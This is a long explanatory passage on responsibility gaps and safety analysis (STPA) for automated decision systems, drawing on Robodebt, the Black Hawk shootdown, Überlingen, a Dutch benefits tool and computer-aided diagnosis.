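Rasmussen's account fits part of the story. Officials were under heavy pressure to find savings. They had occasionally used averaging for years, often with the recipient's agreement, so its wider use seemed like established practice. But the main change was a single decision to make averaging the default and remove the officers who checked it. The scheme was unsafe from the start, and some officials had been told why.

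Robodebt also tests the advice of Kroll and colleagues that investigators should generally assume good faith. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and found serious corrupt conduct by two. One had intentionally misled Social Services officers during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four and referred nobody to prosecutors because they lacked enough admissible evidence. Whoever should answer for the harm, a control structure that relies on officials to report honestly on their own programme can fail when they mislead the people overseeing it.

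Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would strengthen these upper loops. The commission recommended that managers review feedback from front-line staff, that departments identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish those decisions. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions.

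### What correction cost

The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. In 2020 it announced it would refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another $1.751 billion in debts. It paid about $112 million to settle a class action in 2022. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion and about 125,000 registered claimants, so the $475 million averages $3,800 each.

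Claimants who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after averaging stopped.

### A family missing from the model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal points to a different weakness, since in Dobbe's reading the system did not model the harm of a false accusation. Many of the accused families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Some couples divorced, and some people took their own lives. A system that models only the risk of fraud cannot count these harms as errors. Better data might have led to fewer false accusations, but each remaining one would have done as much damage. According to Dobbe, the missing constraints included proper legal protection for anyone who disputed a decision.

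Robodebt had the same gap. Human Services used behavioural research to work out how to push people online, but the Commission found no sign that the department had studied what a sudden debt of thousands of dollars would do to them. The department also didn't consult outside welfare groups, which could have explained those effects.

A benefits office could begin to fill the gap by recording how many families fall behind on their rent in the three months after it stops their payments, and reporting that number alongside the money recovered.

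## How do responsibility gaps arise?

A count of families who fall behind on their rent would help the benefits office only if somebody had the job of keeping it and the power to act on it. In many organisations, nobody has such a job, or somebody has it in name only. Engineers and philosophers both use the term "responsibility gap", but they mean different things by it.

Engineers treat a responsibility gap as a failure of control, in which a safety constraint has no owner or its owner lacks the information, authority or time to enforce it. Philosophers use the term for a harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.

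Either gap can occur without the other. Suppose the software wrongly recommends stopping the cleaner's payment, and the family loses its money. If nobody has the job of checking the income rule because the head of the agency read a warning about it and left the post empty to save money, the constraint has no owner, but the head is clearly to blame. Suppose instead that the constraint has a capable owner, a caseworker with the payslip, the authority to reject the stop and plenty of time. If the caseworker approves the stop because an illness nobody knew about has left them confused that afternoon, nobody deserves blame.

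An office can therefore close one gap without closing the other. Putting a caseworker's name on every decision gives the public someone to blame, but it does not protect the family if the caseworker cannot check the facts.

### Boundaries and overlaps

Leveson adopts Jacques Leplat's idea that accidents are most likely in boundary areas, where two controllers control separate but adjoining processes, and in overlap areas, where both act on the same process.

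Leplat gives the example of a steel plant where accidents often happened at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal showing the furnace's state to transport workers had broken, and each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Leveson also reports a suggestion that such problems increase with the number of management levels between the workers and their first common manager.

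For overlaps, Leplat cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where people worked jointly, although these areas were a small part of the whole. Joint work may be harder or more dangerous than other work, so the figure does not show that sharing control caused the incidents.

Two controllers can give conflicting commands, or each can leave a task to the other. After a faulty data tape led to the loss of a Milstar military satellite, investigators found that nobody had tested the launch software with the actual tape. Each testing group had assumed that another group was doing it.

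### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 15 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistaking them for Iraqi aircraft. All 26 people on board died. The weather was clear, and the crew of an Air Force radar aircraft was on duty to identify and track everything that flew in the area.

One controller in the radar aircraft handled traffic heading to the no-fly zone, and another handled traffic inside it. The first was formally supposed to hand each aircraft over to the second at the boundary. But helicopters usually stayed within a few miles of the boundary and soon left, so crews had stopped handing them over. That day the helicopters flew deep into the zone, still talking to the first controller. Their pilots had given him their destination in code, but he did not know which town it meant and did not look it up.

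Leveson's account shows how many people thought that the helicopters were someone else's concern.

| Person | What they believed |
| --- | --- |
| En-route controller | The helicopters were near the boundary, and handover rules applied only to fighters |
| No-fly zone controller | The surveillance officer was also tracking aircraft in his area |
| Surveillance officer | Her job ended at the zone's southern edge |
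| Officer in charge of combat decisions | The crew tracked helicopters only "as a courtesy", and the fighter pilots would ask him before firing |
| Helicopter pilots | The radar aircraft was tracking them |

Much of this comes from the testimony of people who feared a court-martial, so some of it may be self-serving. The commander of the radar crew testified that nobody had specific responsibility for monitoring helicopters in the zone. But Air Force regulations made the surveillance section responsible for tracking unidentified aircraft throughout the zone. Part of the job was therefore assigned in writing, but the officer concerned did not think it was hers.

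The officer in charge of combat decisions had the authority to stop the attack but lacked the information and time to do so. He did not know where the helicopters were and could not read the symbols on his radar screen. When he heard the lead fighter pilot say "engaged", he took it to mean that the pilots were going down for a closer look, and he did not expect them to fire so quickly.

Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the shootdown, pointed out that a broken radar console had separated the two controllers and that the crew had never trained together. Leveson finds neither explanation convincing, because crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side, and experienced staff were just as confused about who tracked the helicopters. She thinks it more plausible that the managers above them had never made the division of work clear. The Army and the Air Force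 ran separate control structures that joined only at a high level, far from the daily flights.

After the accident, the military required radar crews to watch all the airspace, including any helicopters in it, and to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters. Helicopter pilots had to confirm radio contact at least every twenty minutes. These rules made the radar crews responsible for tracking helicopters and gave them regular information to do it with.

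### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the aircraft collided and told the airliner to descend.

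Seconds later, the two aircraft's coordinated collision-avoidance devices directed the airliner to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, while the cargo crew followed their device, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Leveson notes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

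The people in the Black Hawk case had left a job to one another. Over Germany, the controller and the devices both did the job, but their instructions conflicted. The controller could not see the devices' instructions, and the devices did not take his into account. German investigators found that the international rules on using these devices were incomplete and partly contradictory. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow the device even if a controller tells them otherwise.

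An organisation that adds a second reviewer for safety needs the same kind of rule. Otherwise the reviewers may contradict each other, or each may check less carefully because the other is there.

### Analysing shared control

The four types of unsafe control action describe what one controller does. An analyst who works through them one controller at a time can miss dangers that come from combinations. Two doctoral theses at MIT extended STPA to cover these combinations.

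Kip Johnson's thesis (2017) added an analysis of coordination, which examines what controllers need to work together, such as a way to communicate, clear authority and the ability to predict one another. At Überlingen, the controller and the devices had the same goal but no way to exchange information, and the pilots had no clear rule of priority. Andrew Kopeikin's thesis (2024) deals with teams of people and machines that share control, and includes a search for unsafe combinations of their actions.

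In the benefits office, suppose that a caseworker and an appeals officer can each restore a payment that the office stopped by mistake.

| | Appeals officer restores it | Appeals officer does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Caseworker restores it** | The family receives two payments and owes one back | The family receives its money |
| **Caseworker does not** | The family receives its money | The family receives nothing |

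Whether it is safe to restore the payment or leave it alone depends on what the other person does. Ten controllers who can each act or not act produce 1,024 combinations, not counting differences in timing, so an analyst has to group them, for example into cases where nobody acts, some act and everybody acts.

### Harm without a culprit

Matthias writes about machines that learn while in use. He imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they do.

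He dismisses, in a footnote, the idea of having a human expert check the output of software that diagnoses lung cancer. He argues that the software exists for places that have no expert, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. This dismissal is too hasty, because an expert might check a sample or catch an absurd result without repeating the whole diagnosis. But his argument is a fair warning to any office that buys software because its staff cannot review every case and then relies on the same staff to catch the software's mistakes.

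Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that none of the four requires a machine that learns.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse for the wrongful stop |
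| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | The caseworker cannot tell the cleaner why they approved it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | The contractor keeps the scoring rules secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The programmers think that hardship is not their concern |

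Their account of the third gap fits welfare offices well. Officials who met claimants used to have considerable discretion, but software moves much of it to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whom the public rarely sees. The cleaner can find the caseworker, but a programmer she will never meet may have had more influence on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar result at an Indian ration shop that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, where no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for refusing someone food.

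Many philosophers and lawyers doubt that the culpability gap is serious, because employers and manufacturers already have duties that cover most of it. A company that sells a learning lift knows that the lift will sometimes make mistakes, even if the company cannot predict which ones. Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without adequate warnings. Employers must often pay for their employees' wrongs even when the employers did nothing wrong, and Huberman (2021) applies that principle to machines in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*.

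Others accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters much. Peter Königs holds that the gap exists but is not a problem, according to the philosopher Marc Champagne, who criticises this view. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare learning machines to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Society tolerates this if the risk is as low as feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but that this is disputed for AI.

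The sceptics seem right that harm without a culprit is uncommon in supervised systems. In Tempe, at Knight Capital and in Robodebt, investigators traced the harm to choices that people could have made differently. Robodebt's central calculation, a division by 26, was predictable. But a duty to pay compensation covers only part of what is missing. The cleaner may get her money back without learning why she lost it, and only if she has the means to make a claim.

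### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. Here, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology at the operator's expense.

Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. But the control room did not show the cooling water level directly, and managers had let trouble with a clogged pipe continue for weeks rather than shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been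 a minor incident.

Elish relies largely on press coverage of a few famous accidents, which shows that such blaming happens but not how often. The label also does not settle how much blame an operator deserves. Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator, who had almost no warning from the software but had also chosen to watch a television show. A better way to judge such cases is to ask whether the person had the information, authority and time to prevent the harm. An essay published by AIhub adds that operators do the daily corrective work that prevents most failures, and that the machine gets the credit for this work.

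An organisation can create a crumple zone on purpose. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes Ben Green's argument that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, fears instead that when driverless taxis call on remote assistants, neither the designer nor the operator will be accountable. The University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* recommends that legislators identify and minimise roles in which responsibility falls on someone who is only monitoring.

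Restricting what a supervisor can do might prevent some mistakes. But as *Don't blame me* (2026) points out, a person with less freedom to act may no longer be genuinely responsible, and having someone responsible was one of the reasons for having a person there.

### A formal account of the human in the loop

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for anything from a stop button to a long exchange with a machine. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort these set-ups using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They treat the person as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program can consult. A consultation counts as a real query only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power to halt the machine does not count.

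| Class | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function | The software proposes a stop, and the caseworker can only let it through or block it |
| Endpoint action | One, which settles the output | Many-one reduction | The software offers several responses, and the caseworker chooses one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | The software asks about pay dates and uses the answer to decide what to ask next |

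A set-up can change from one class to another. A caseworker who always stops the payment when the score is above 80 has turned the choice into a fixed rule that the software could apply just as well.

The classes leave out some things that matter for safety. Approving each decision and watching with a stop button both count as trivial monitoring, although an inattentive caseworker does far more harm in the second arrangement. The classes also don't account for what people can manage. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a program could replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 2^20 options, which is more than a million and too many for anyone to read.

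They therefore add five categories of failure: in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside circumstances. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris involved most of them. The alarm message did not specify where the fire was. The employee who received it was on his third day and working alone, and the guard he sent went to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager did not answer. French alarms do not call the brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called it.

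Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning legal responsibility for it. Each extra query makes the result easier to explain because it reveals something about what the machine is doing. But each answer also changes what the machine does next, so it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm.

They argue for this informally and do not derive it from their definitions, and it looks more like a tendency than a law. If the software follows fixed rules and keeps a log, an investigator can rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This becomes difficult if the software learns, or if the changed answer would have led the caseworker to answer later questions differently. Responsibility may also be easy to assign in a simple set-up only because there is one obvious person to name,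 and that person may be in a moral crumple zone.

For cases where nobody can tell who caused the harm, they suggest borrowing from British asbestos law. Some workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them, and doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused it. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk. An employer that accounted for 30 per cent of the exposure might owe 30 per cent of the damages, though a later statute let victims claim the full amount from any one employer. A similar rule could make a software supplier and a benefits agency share the cost of wrongly stopping someone's benefits. Years of exposure are easy to count, but a court would have no such measure for comparing a bad income rule with an excessive caseload.

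### Blame and learning

Leveson argues that the search for culprits gets in the way of preventing the next accident. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified 130 factors, but the military court-martialled only one person, the senior director on the radar aircraft, and acquitted him. She says that witnesses feared trial, so their testimony cannot establish exactly what went wrong in the division of tracking duties. She also suspects that some of their explanations were excuses they thought of afterwards. In her view, knowing more about an accident makes it harder to hold one person responsible and easier to find ways to prevent another.

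Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to keep blame. People who can always avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, and their victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who have been wronged also need a legitimate target for their anger, and may otherwise look for a scapegoat. This happened after the Überlingen collision. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the air traffic controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company over the crash and acquitted four others.

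Leveson's argument against blame is strongest for honest mistakes, where punishment discourages other people from speaking up. US pilots reported far fewer near-collisions after they lost their immunity. The argument is weaker for deceit. The Robodebt officials who misled colleagues and the Ombudsman had already cut off the feedback that a blame-free inquiry needs, and sparing them blame would not have restored it.

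Investigating and judging can be separate jobs, as they are for the NTSB, whose reports litigants cannot use. Witnesses then have less to fear from helping investigators, but victims may have to prove their case without the best account of what happened.

### Finding the gaps in advance

Before an accident happens, a benefits office can find the constraints that nobody can enforce by listing each constraint, who is responsible for it, and what means they have to enforce it.

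| Constraint | Owner | Information | Authority | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not stop an entitled household's payment | Caseworker | Score and payroll record, but no payslip | Can reject the stop | Has five minutes per file, needs twenty |
| Restore a wrongly stopped payment before the rent is due | Caseworker | Hears of it only if the family complains | Needs a manager's signature | Rent is due in ten days, and the file waits nine |
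| Suspend the software if it misjudges a whole group | Caseworker | Sees only their own files | Can suspend it | Must act before the next nightly run |
| Correct the income rule | Nobody | The office has the cases, the contractor has the code | The contractor needs an order from the office | Must finish before the next month with two paydays |

The first row has an owner, so an organisation chart would show no gap. But a caseworker with 90 recommendations to clear in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each. A proper check takes 20 minutes, so the caseworker could do only 22. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when there are more decisions than people can check, they rely on automated signals out of necessity rather than personal bias. Training the caseworker to be more sceptical would not give them more time. The office could hire more staff, have the software flag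 fewer households, or keep paying each household until someone has checked its case.

In the second row, waiting uses up almost all the time, which is a reason to let caseworkers restore payments without a signature. In the third row, the caseworker has the power to suspend the software but cannot see a pattern across the office. A shared tally of rejected recommendations would reveal it.

The last row is a boundary area like the one in the steel plant. The office expects the contractor to fix the rule, and the contractor is waiting for an order. The head of the agency has authority over both the office and the contract, so he or she has to give someone the job. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) recommends defining decision rights, escalation routes and override powers explicitly as system requirements.

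The owners should fill in their own rows, because a manager may write "can reject the stop" where a caseworker knows that rejecting too many stops leads to a reprimand. A completed table also makes blame fairer, because a manager who has read that a caseworker has five minutes for a twenty-minute check cannot later claim ignorance.

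## How are unsafe control actions found before an accident?

A benefits office can assign owners only to the constraints it has identified. STPA, the hazard analysis based on Leveson's accident model, is a procedure for finding the ones it has missed before someone gets hurt. An analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the control structure, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could happen.

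Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before engineers have designed anything. They cite a 1984 estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety come in the earliest stage of a project, when changes are cheapest. An office that has already bought its software can still use the method, but will have to patch any gaps it finds in the existing system.

### Naming the losses

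The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system which losses they want to prevent. Suppose claimants, caseworkers and the finance ministry name three between them.

| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An entitled family loses income that it needs | H1: the office is not paying an entitled household | Pay every entitled household, and restore a wrongly stopped payment before the rent is due |
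| The office misspends public money and cannot recover it | H2: the office is paying a household that is not entitled | Do not pay such households, and notice any overpayment while they can still repay it |
| Someone cannot contest a wrong decision | H3: a household has lost its payment without learning why or how to object | Explain the decision and how to object while there is still time to appeal |

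Each constraint reverses a hazard, and the first two also cover what the office must do if the hazard occurs anyway.

Beginners often confuse hazards with their causes. Leveson and Thomas classify "operator is distracted" as a cause because it describes one component, not the state of the whole system. In the office, listing "the caseworker is in a hurry" as a hazard would be the same mistake. An analyst who started there would look for ways to slow caseworkers down and might never check whether the software can read a payslip.

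Reducing one hazard can increase another. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a pump that hospital patients use to give themselves painkillers. An overdose is a hazard, but so is an underdose, because a pump that never released any drug would not relieve a patient's pain. Similarly, the office could avoid H1 by never stopping a payment, but that would lead to H2. Caseworkers rarely have perfect information, so the office cannot rule out both. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank their losses, but an analyst cannot calculate the right ranking.

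### Drawing the control structure

The analyst then lists who or what controls the process, what each controller can do, and what each one finds out.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment system | Pays the household or stops paying it | The bank's notice if a transfer fails |
| Software | Recommends a stop | Nightly payroll records |
| Caseworker | Approves or overrides a recommendation, suspends the software, orders a payment by hand | The score and payroll record, complaints about their own decisions, and the household's answers if they call |
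| Team manager | Sets caseloads and instructions | A weekly count of closed cases |
| Contractor | Changes the software's rules | Reports of crashes |
| Head of the agency | Sets budgets and policy, orders changes from the contractor | Monthly spending figures |
| Appeals tribunal | Orders the office to restore a payment | Appeals from households |

Some flaws are visible at this point. The contractor can correct the income rule but hears only about crashes, so it doesn't learn when the software wrongly recommends stopping a payment. The tribunal does learn about wrongful stops, but each of its orders restores a single payment and reaches only the caseworker.

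The analyst can find less obvious gaps by working backwards from each controller's responsibilities. For example, the caseworker is responsible for not stopping an entitled household's payment, so they need to know whether the wages recorded in May cover one month or two four-week periods. They can tell from the dates of the pay periods, but no channel in the table supplies those dates unless the caseworker calls.

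An analyst may be unsure whether the software's recommendation is a command or feedback to the caseworker. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two usually makes little difference. An analyst who treats the recommendation as feedback will not examine it as a control action, but will find the same dangers later, when asking what happens if feedback is wrong or late.

### Testing each action against the four types

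The analyst now asks, for each control action, in what context each of the four types of unsafe control action would lead to a hazard. For the caseworker's three main actions, the contexts might be as follows.

| Action | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Ended too soon or kept up too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a stop | The household is no longer entitled (H2) | The household is still entitled (H1) | The household has not had time to answer the office's letter (H1, H3) | Does not apply |
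| Override a stop | The software has misread the household's income (H1) | Someone in the household really has found a better-paid job (H2) | The rent is already overdue (H1) | The override lapses while the misleading record is still in use (H1), or continues after the household's income rises (H2) |
| Suspend the software | It is misreading a whole group of households (H1) | It is working properly, and staff cannot check every claim by hand (H1, H2) | Colleagues have already approved that night's recommendations (H1) | Someone switches it on again before the contractor has fixed the rule (H1), or it stays off while a backlog grows (H1, H2) |

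Each context must describe the actual situation, not what the caseworker believes about it. "The caseworker approves a stop because they think the family's income has doubled" combines an unsafe action with one possible cause, so the analyst may overlook other causes. The analyst also should not leave a cell empty just because a safeguard exists. A family that wrongly loses its payment can appeal, but in STPA the analyst assumes the worst case, in which the family doesn't appeal.

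An analyst might write "does not apply" in the cell about how long an override lasts, as for an approval, because an override looks like a single act. Leveson and Thomas advise rechecking every such entry. In this office the software scores every household every night, so an override that covers only one recommendation lasts less than a day.

### From an unsafe action to a requirement

In the last step, the analyst explains how an unsafe action could happen. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake here is to list single factors, such as "time pressure", instead of describing a scenario that connects them.

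As in the cleaner's case, a caseworker could approve a stop when the household is still entitled because the software adds together two four-weekly wages and the screen does not show the pay periods. The caseworker then follows the instruction to approve whatever the payroll record supports.

A safety requirement should be specific enough to test. For example, the software must convert each wage to a daily rate, using the period that the wage covers, before it compares the household's income with the limit. "Caseworkers must check income carefully" would be a poor requirement, because nobody could test whether the office had met it. To test the software, the office could invent 100 households with four-weekly wages and incomes safely below the limit, and run a full year of their records through it. The software should not recommend any stops. The test has to cover a full year because only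 one month of the year has two paydays.

In the scenario for the short-lived override, a caseworker calls the family on Tuesday, learns about the payslips and overrides the stop. The caseworker records the reason in the case file, which the approval screen does not show. That night the software reads the same payroll record, gives the same score and sends the same recommendation to a second caseworker, who approves it. The family loses its money on Wednesday, although the first caseworker had established that it was entitled to it.

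The requirement is that the software must not repeat a recommendation after an override unless it has received a new record, and that any new recommendation must show the earlier override and the reason for it. A tester could override an invented case, run the nightly scoring thirty times without changing the records, and check that no recommendation appears. The tester should then add a record of a pay rise and check that a recommendation does appear. Without this second check, a contractor could pass the test by making the software ignore the household forever, which would lead to H2.

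Analysts also look for cases in which the controller gives the right order but it isn't carried out in time. For example, a caseworker might order a payment on Friday afternoon, just after the payment system's weekly run, so the family waits another week. Thomas suggests writing timing requirements in a fixed form that states an action, a deadline and the event that starts the clock, such as "The payment system must send the money within one working day of the caseworker's order."

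The analyst labels every requirement with the scenario, the unsafe action, the hazard and the loss it came from. If the contractor later proposes dropping the record of overrides to save money, the office can look up which families that record protects.

### A Dutch benefits tool

In a real office, the analyst has to find out who controls what, often from documents that leave much of it out. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this an outsider could reconstruct for Avola, a benefits tool used in an unnamed Dutch city. Avola applies the written rules of welfare law and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant is eligible. The city describes it in a public algorithm register, an online list that is supposed to let citizens and journalists see how the government uses algorithms.

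Of the eight participants, four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two for civil society organisations. The researchers interviewed the city's staff and drafted a map of the control structure from the register and other documents. The ombudsman's staff and the civil society members discussed the register in a first workshop. Six of the eight participants then corrected and extended the map in two further three-hour workshops. The researchers merged the six maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves, identifying four loss scenarios.

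| Safeguard | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The caseworker | Out-of-date records lead to a wrong recommendation, and the caseworker accepts it because the tool seems only to apply the law |
| The complaints procedure | Staff settle complaints one at a time, so nobody notices a pattern or asks the contractor to correct the tool |
| The ombudsman | The city's documents mention "legal tests" of the tool but do not describe them, so the ombudsman cannot properly answer a citizen's complaint |
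| The courts and the public | Outsiders have no figures on the tool's errors, so they cannot prove a case against it |

The most concrete finding was that error figures were missing. The register said only that the city had assessed the tool's effects on fundamental rights and data protection, and didn't give the results. City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. Its answer to a question about error metrics was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of expertise or resources, and note that the contractor may have tested the tool more rigorously than the assessment shows. They found no evidence in the assessment that the tool had violated anyone's rights.

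Participants added much that the register left out, and what they added depended on their jobs. City staff explained that the aldermen had commissioned the tool and relied on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve it. Civil society members added ways to complain through the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software, whom the contractor answered to, and whether its "incident reports" described wrong decisions or only technical errors. A member of the ombudsman's staff raised the problem of out-of-date records, which became part of the first scenario.

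De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have found these hazards from the register alone. This is convincing, but they do not separate what the participants contributed from what the researchers learned by reading the internal assessment, on which three of the four scenarios partly depend. The scenarios are also hypothetical. No caseworkers took part, so the first scenario relies on research from elsewhere and on a civil society member's doubts about caseworkers' working conditions. A caseworker could, for instance, have confirmed or denied the researchers' suggestion that caseworkers may hesitate to reject the tool's advice because they would have to justify the rejection in writing to quality assurance staff.

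The ombudsman's staff added the least to the maps and doubted the method. One said that their work was about "the human interest", and that this was a completely different way of thinking from a systems view. The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. That description is fair, because in a control structure a family is part of the process that others control. A decision's effects on people come into STPA in the first step, when stakeholders name the losses, but the researchers had asked the participants to concentrate on the second step.

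### Computer-aided diagnosis

In some hospitals, software examines a medical image, such as a photograph of a mole, and proposes a diagnosis for a clinician to accept or reject. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to analyse how the clinician and the software work together. They named five hazards:

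- The clinician relies too heavily on the software.
- The clinician is biased against the software.
- The software's explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
- Communication between the clinician and the software breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the software's output.

From these they derived 12 unsafe control actions, such as a clinician not verifying a diagnosis, and 22 loss scenarios. They then condensed the results into six guidelines for designers:

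1. Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
2. Show whether the software has finished and how confident it is.
3. Let clinicians ask for more explanation.
4. Encourage clinicians to trust the software neither too much nor too little.
5. Show when different methods of explaining a diagnosis disagree.
6. Keep the screen simple enough for a busy clinic.

The researchers built a prototype screen that follows the guidelines, with a confidence score, prompts to reflect and a score for how much the explanations agree. Their validation tested only the idea behind the agreement score, using 40 images of moles and melanomas and the image classifier AlexNet. Two of their explanation methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis. To compare them, the researchers divided the area that both methods highlighted by the area that at least one highlighted, which gives 1 if the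 highlighted areas are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. They counted 0.4 or less as low agreement, and the average was 0.13. Two other methods, which rank the concepts behind a diagnosis, had an average similarity of 0.70, but on a different scale.

Hagiwara and colleagues argue that low agreement between explanations can warn a clinician about a doubtful case. Their experiment does not establish this, because it did not test whether the software was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed. No clinicians took part, so it also does not show how clinicians would respond to such a warning. The researchers acknowledge that explanations can agree and all reflect the same mistake, and they plan to test the screen with clinicians.

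The paper's own figures suggest a more practical problem, which is that the great majority of images would trigger the warning, so it would not tell a clinician which ones to check. The agreement scores had a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1, so the cut-off of 0.4 is nearly three standard deviations above the average. In the paper's example, the software confidently identifies an unusual mole as a melanoma, and an agreement score of 0.363, below the cut-off, prompts the clinician to look again. But that score is almost three times the average, so the explanations for this image agreed unusually well.

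### Can anyone enforce "must not rely too heavily"?

Hagiwara and colleagues turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, as the method prescribes. The first constraint is that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the software. To enforce it, a hospital would have to know how much reliance is too much and be able to observe how much a clinician relies on the software. Counting how often the clinician agrees with the software is not enough, because a clinician who accepts 95 per cent of its diagnoses may be careless or may be working with software that is right 95 per cent of the time.

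The second constraint is that the clinician must not be biased against the software. The two constraints don't define the acceptable range between them, so after a mistake a hospital could say that the clinician had broken one or the other, whatever the clinician had decided.

The difficulty starts with treating over-reliance on software as a hazard. By Leveson and Thomas's test, it is a cause, as distraction is. De Troya and colleagues also list causes as hazards, including "opaque decision logic". A hazard for the whole system would be that a patient with melanoma is going without treatment, or that a healthy patient is receiving it. An analyst who started there would look for the causes and find over-reliance among them, along with poor images and a faulty classifier. Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately left data quality and algorithm failures out of their analysis to concentrate on the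 clinician. But how far a clinician should rely on software depends on how often it is wrong, so the analysis leaves out information needed to give the constraint a definite meaning.

One constraint the hospital could enforce is that the software must not display its diagnosis until the clinician has recorded one. The software can enforce this itself, and a tester can check it in a minute. The constraint would let the hospital measure how often clinicians abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the software's, though it would not prevent this or stop them from recording a careless guess. Suppose that clinicians first record the right diagnosis in 900 cases. If the software proposes a wrong one in 40 of these, and clinicians accept it in 10 of the 40, they have abandoned a correct diagnosis in a quarter of the cases in which the software proposed a wrong one.

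The hospital could set a limit on that share, and redesign or suspend the software if clinicians exceed it. This places the constraint on the hospital, which has far more power than a clinician to change the software, training and workload. However, the measure can miss errors, because hospitals mostly learn whether a diagnosis was right from biopsies, and doctors do not usually biopsy a mole that looks harmless. If the software leads a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis of melanoma, the hospital may not find out for months or years.

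### Who chooses the losses and the boundary?

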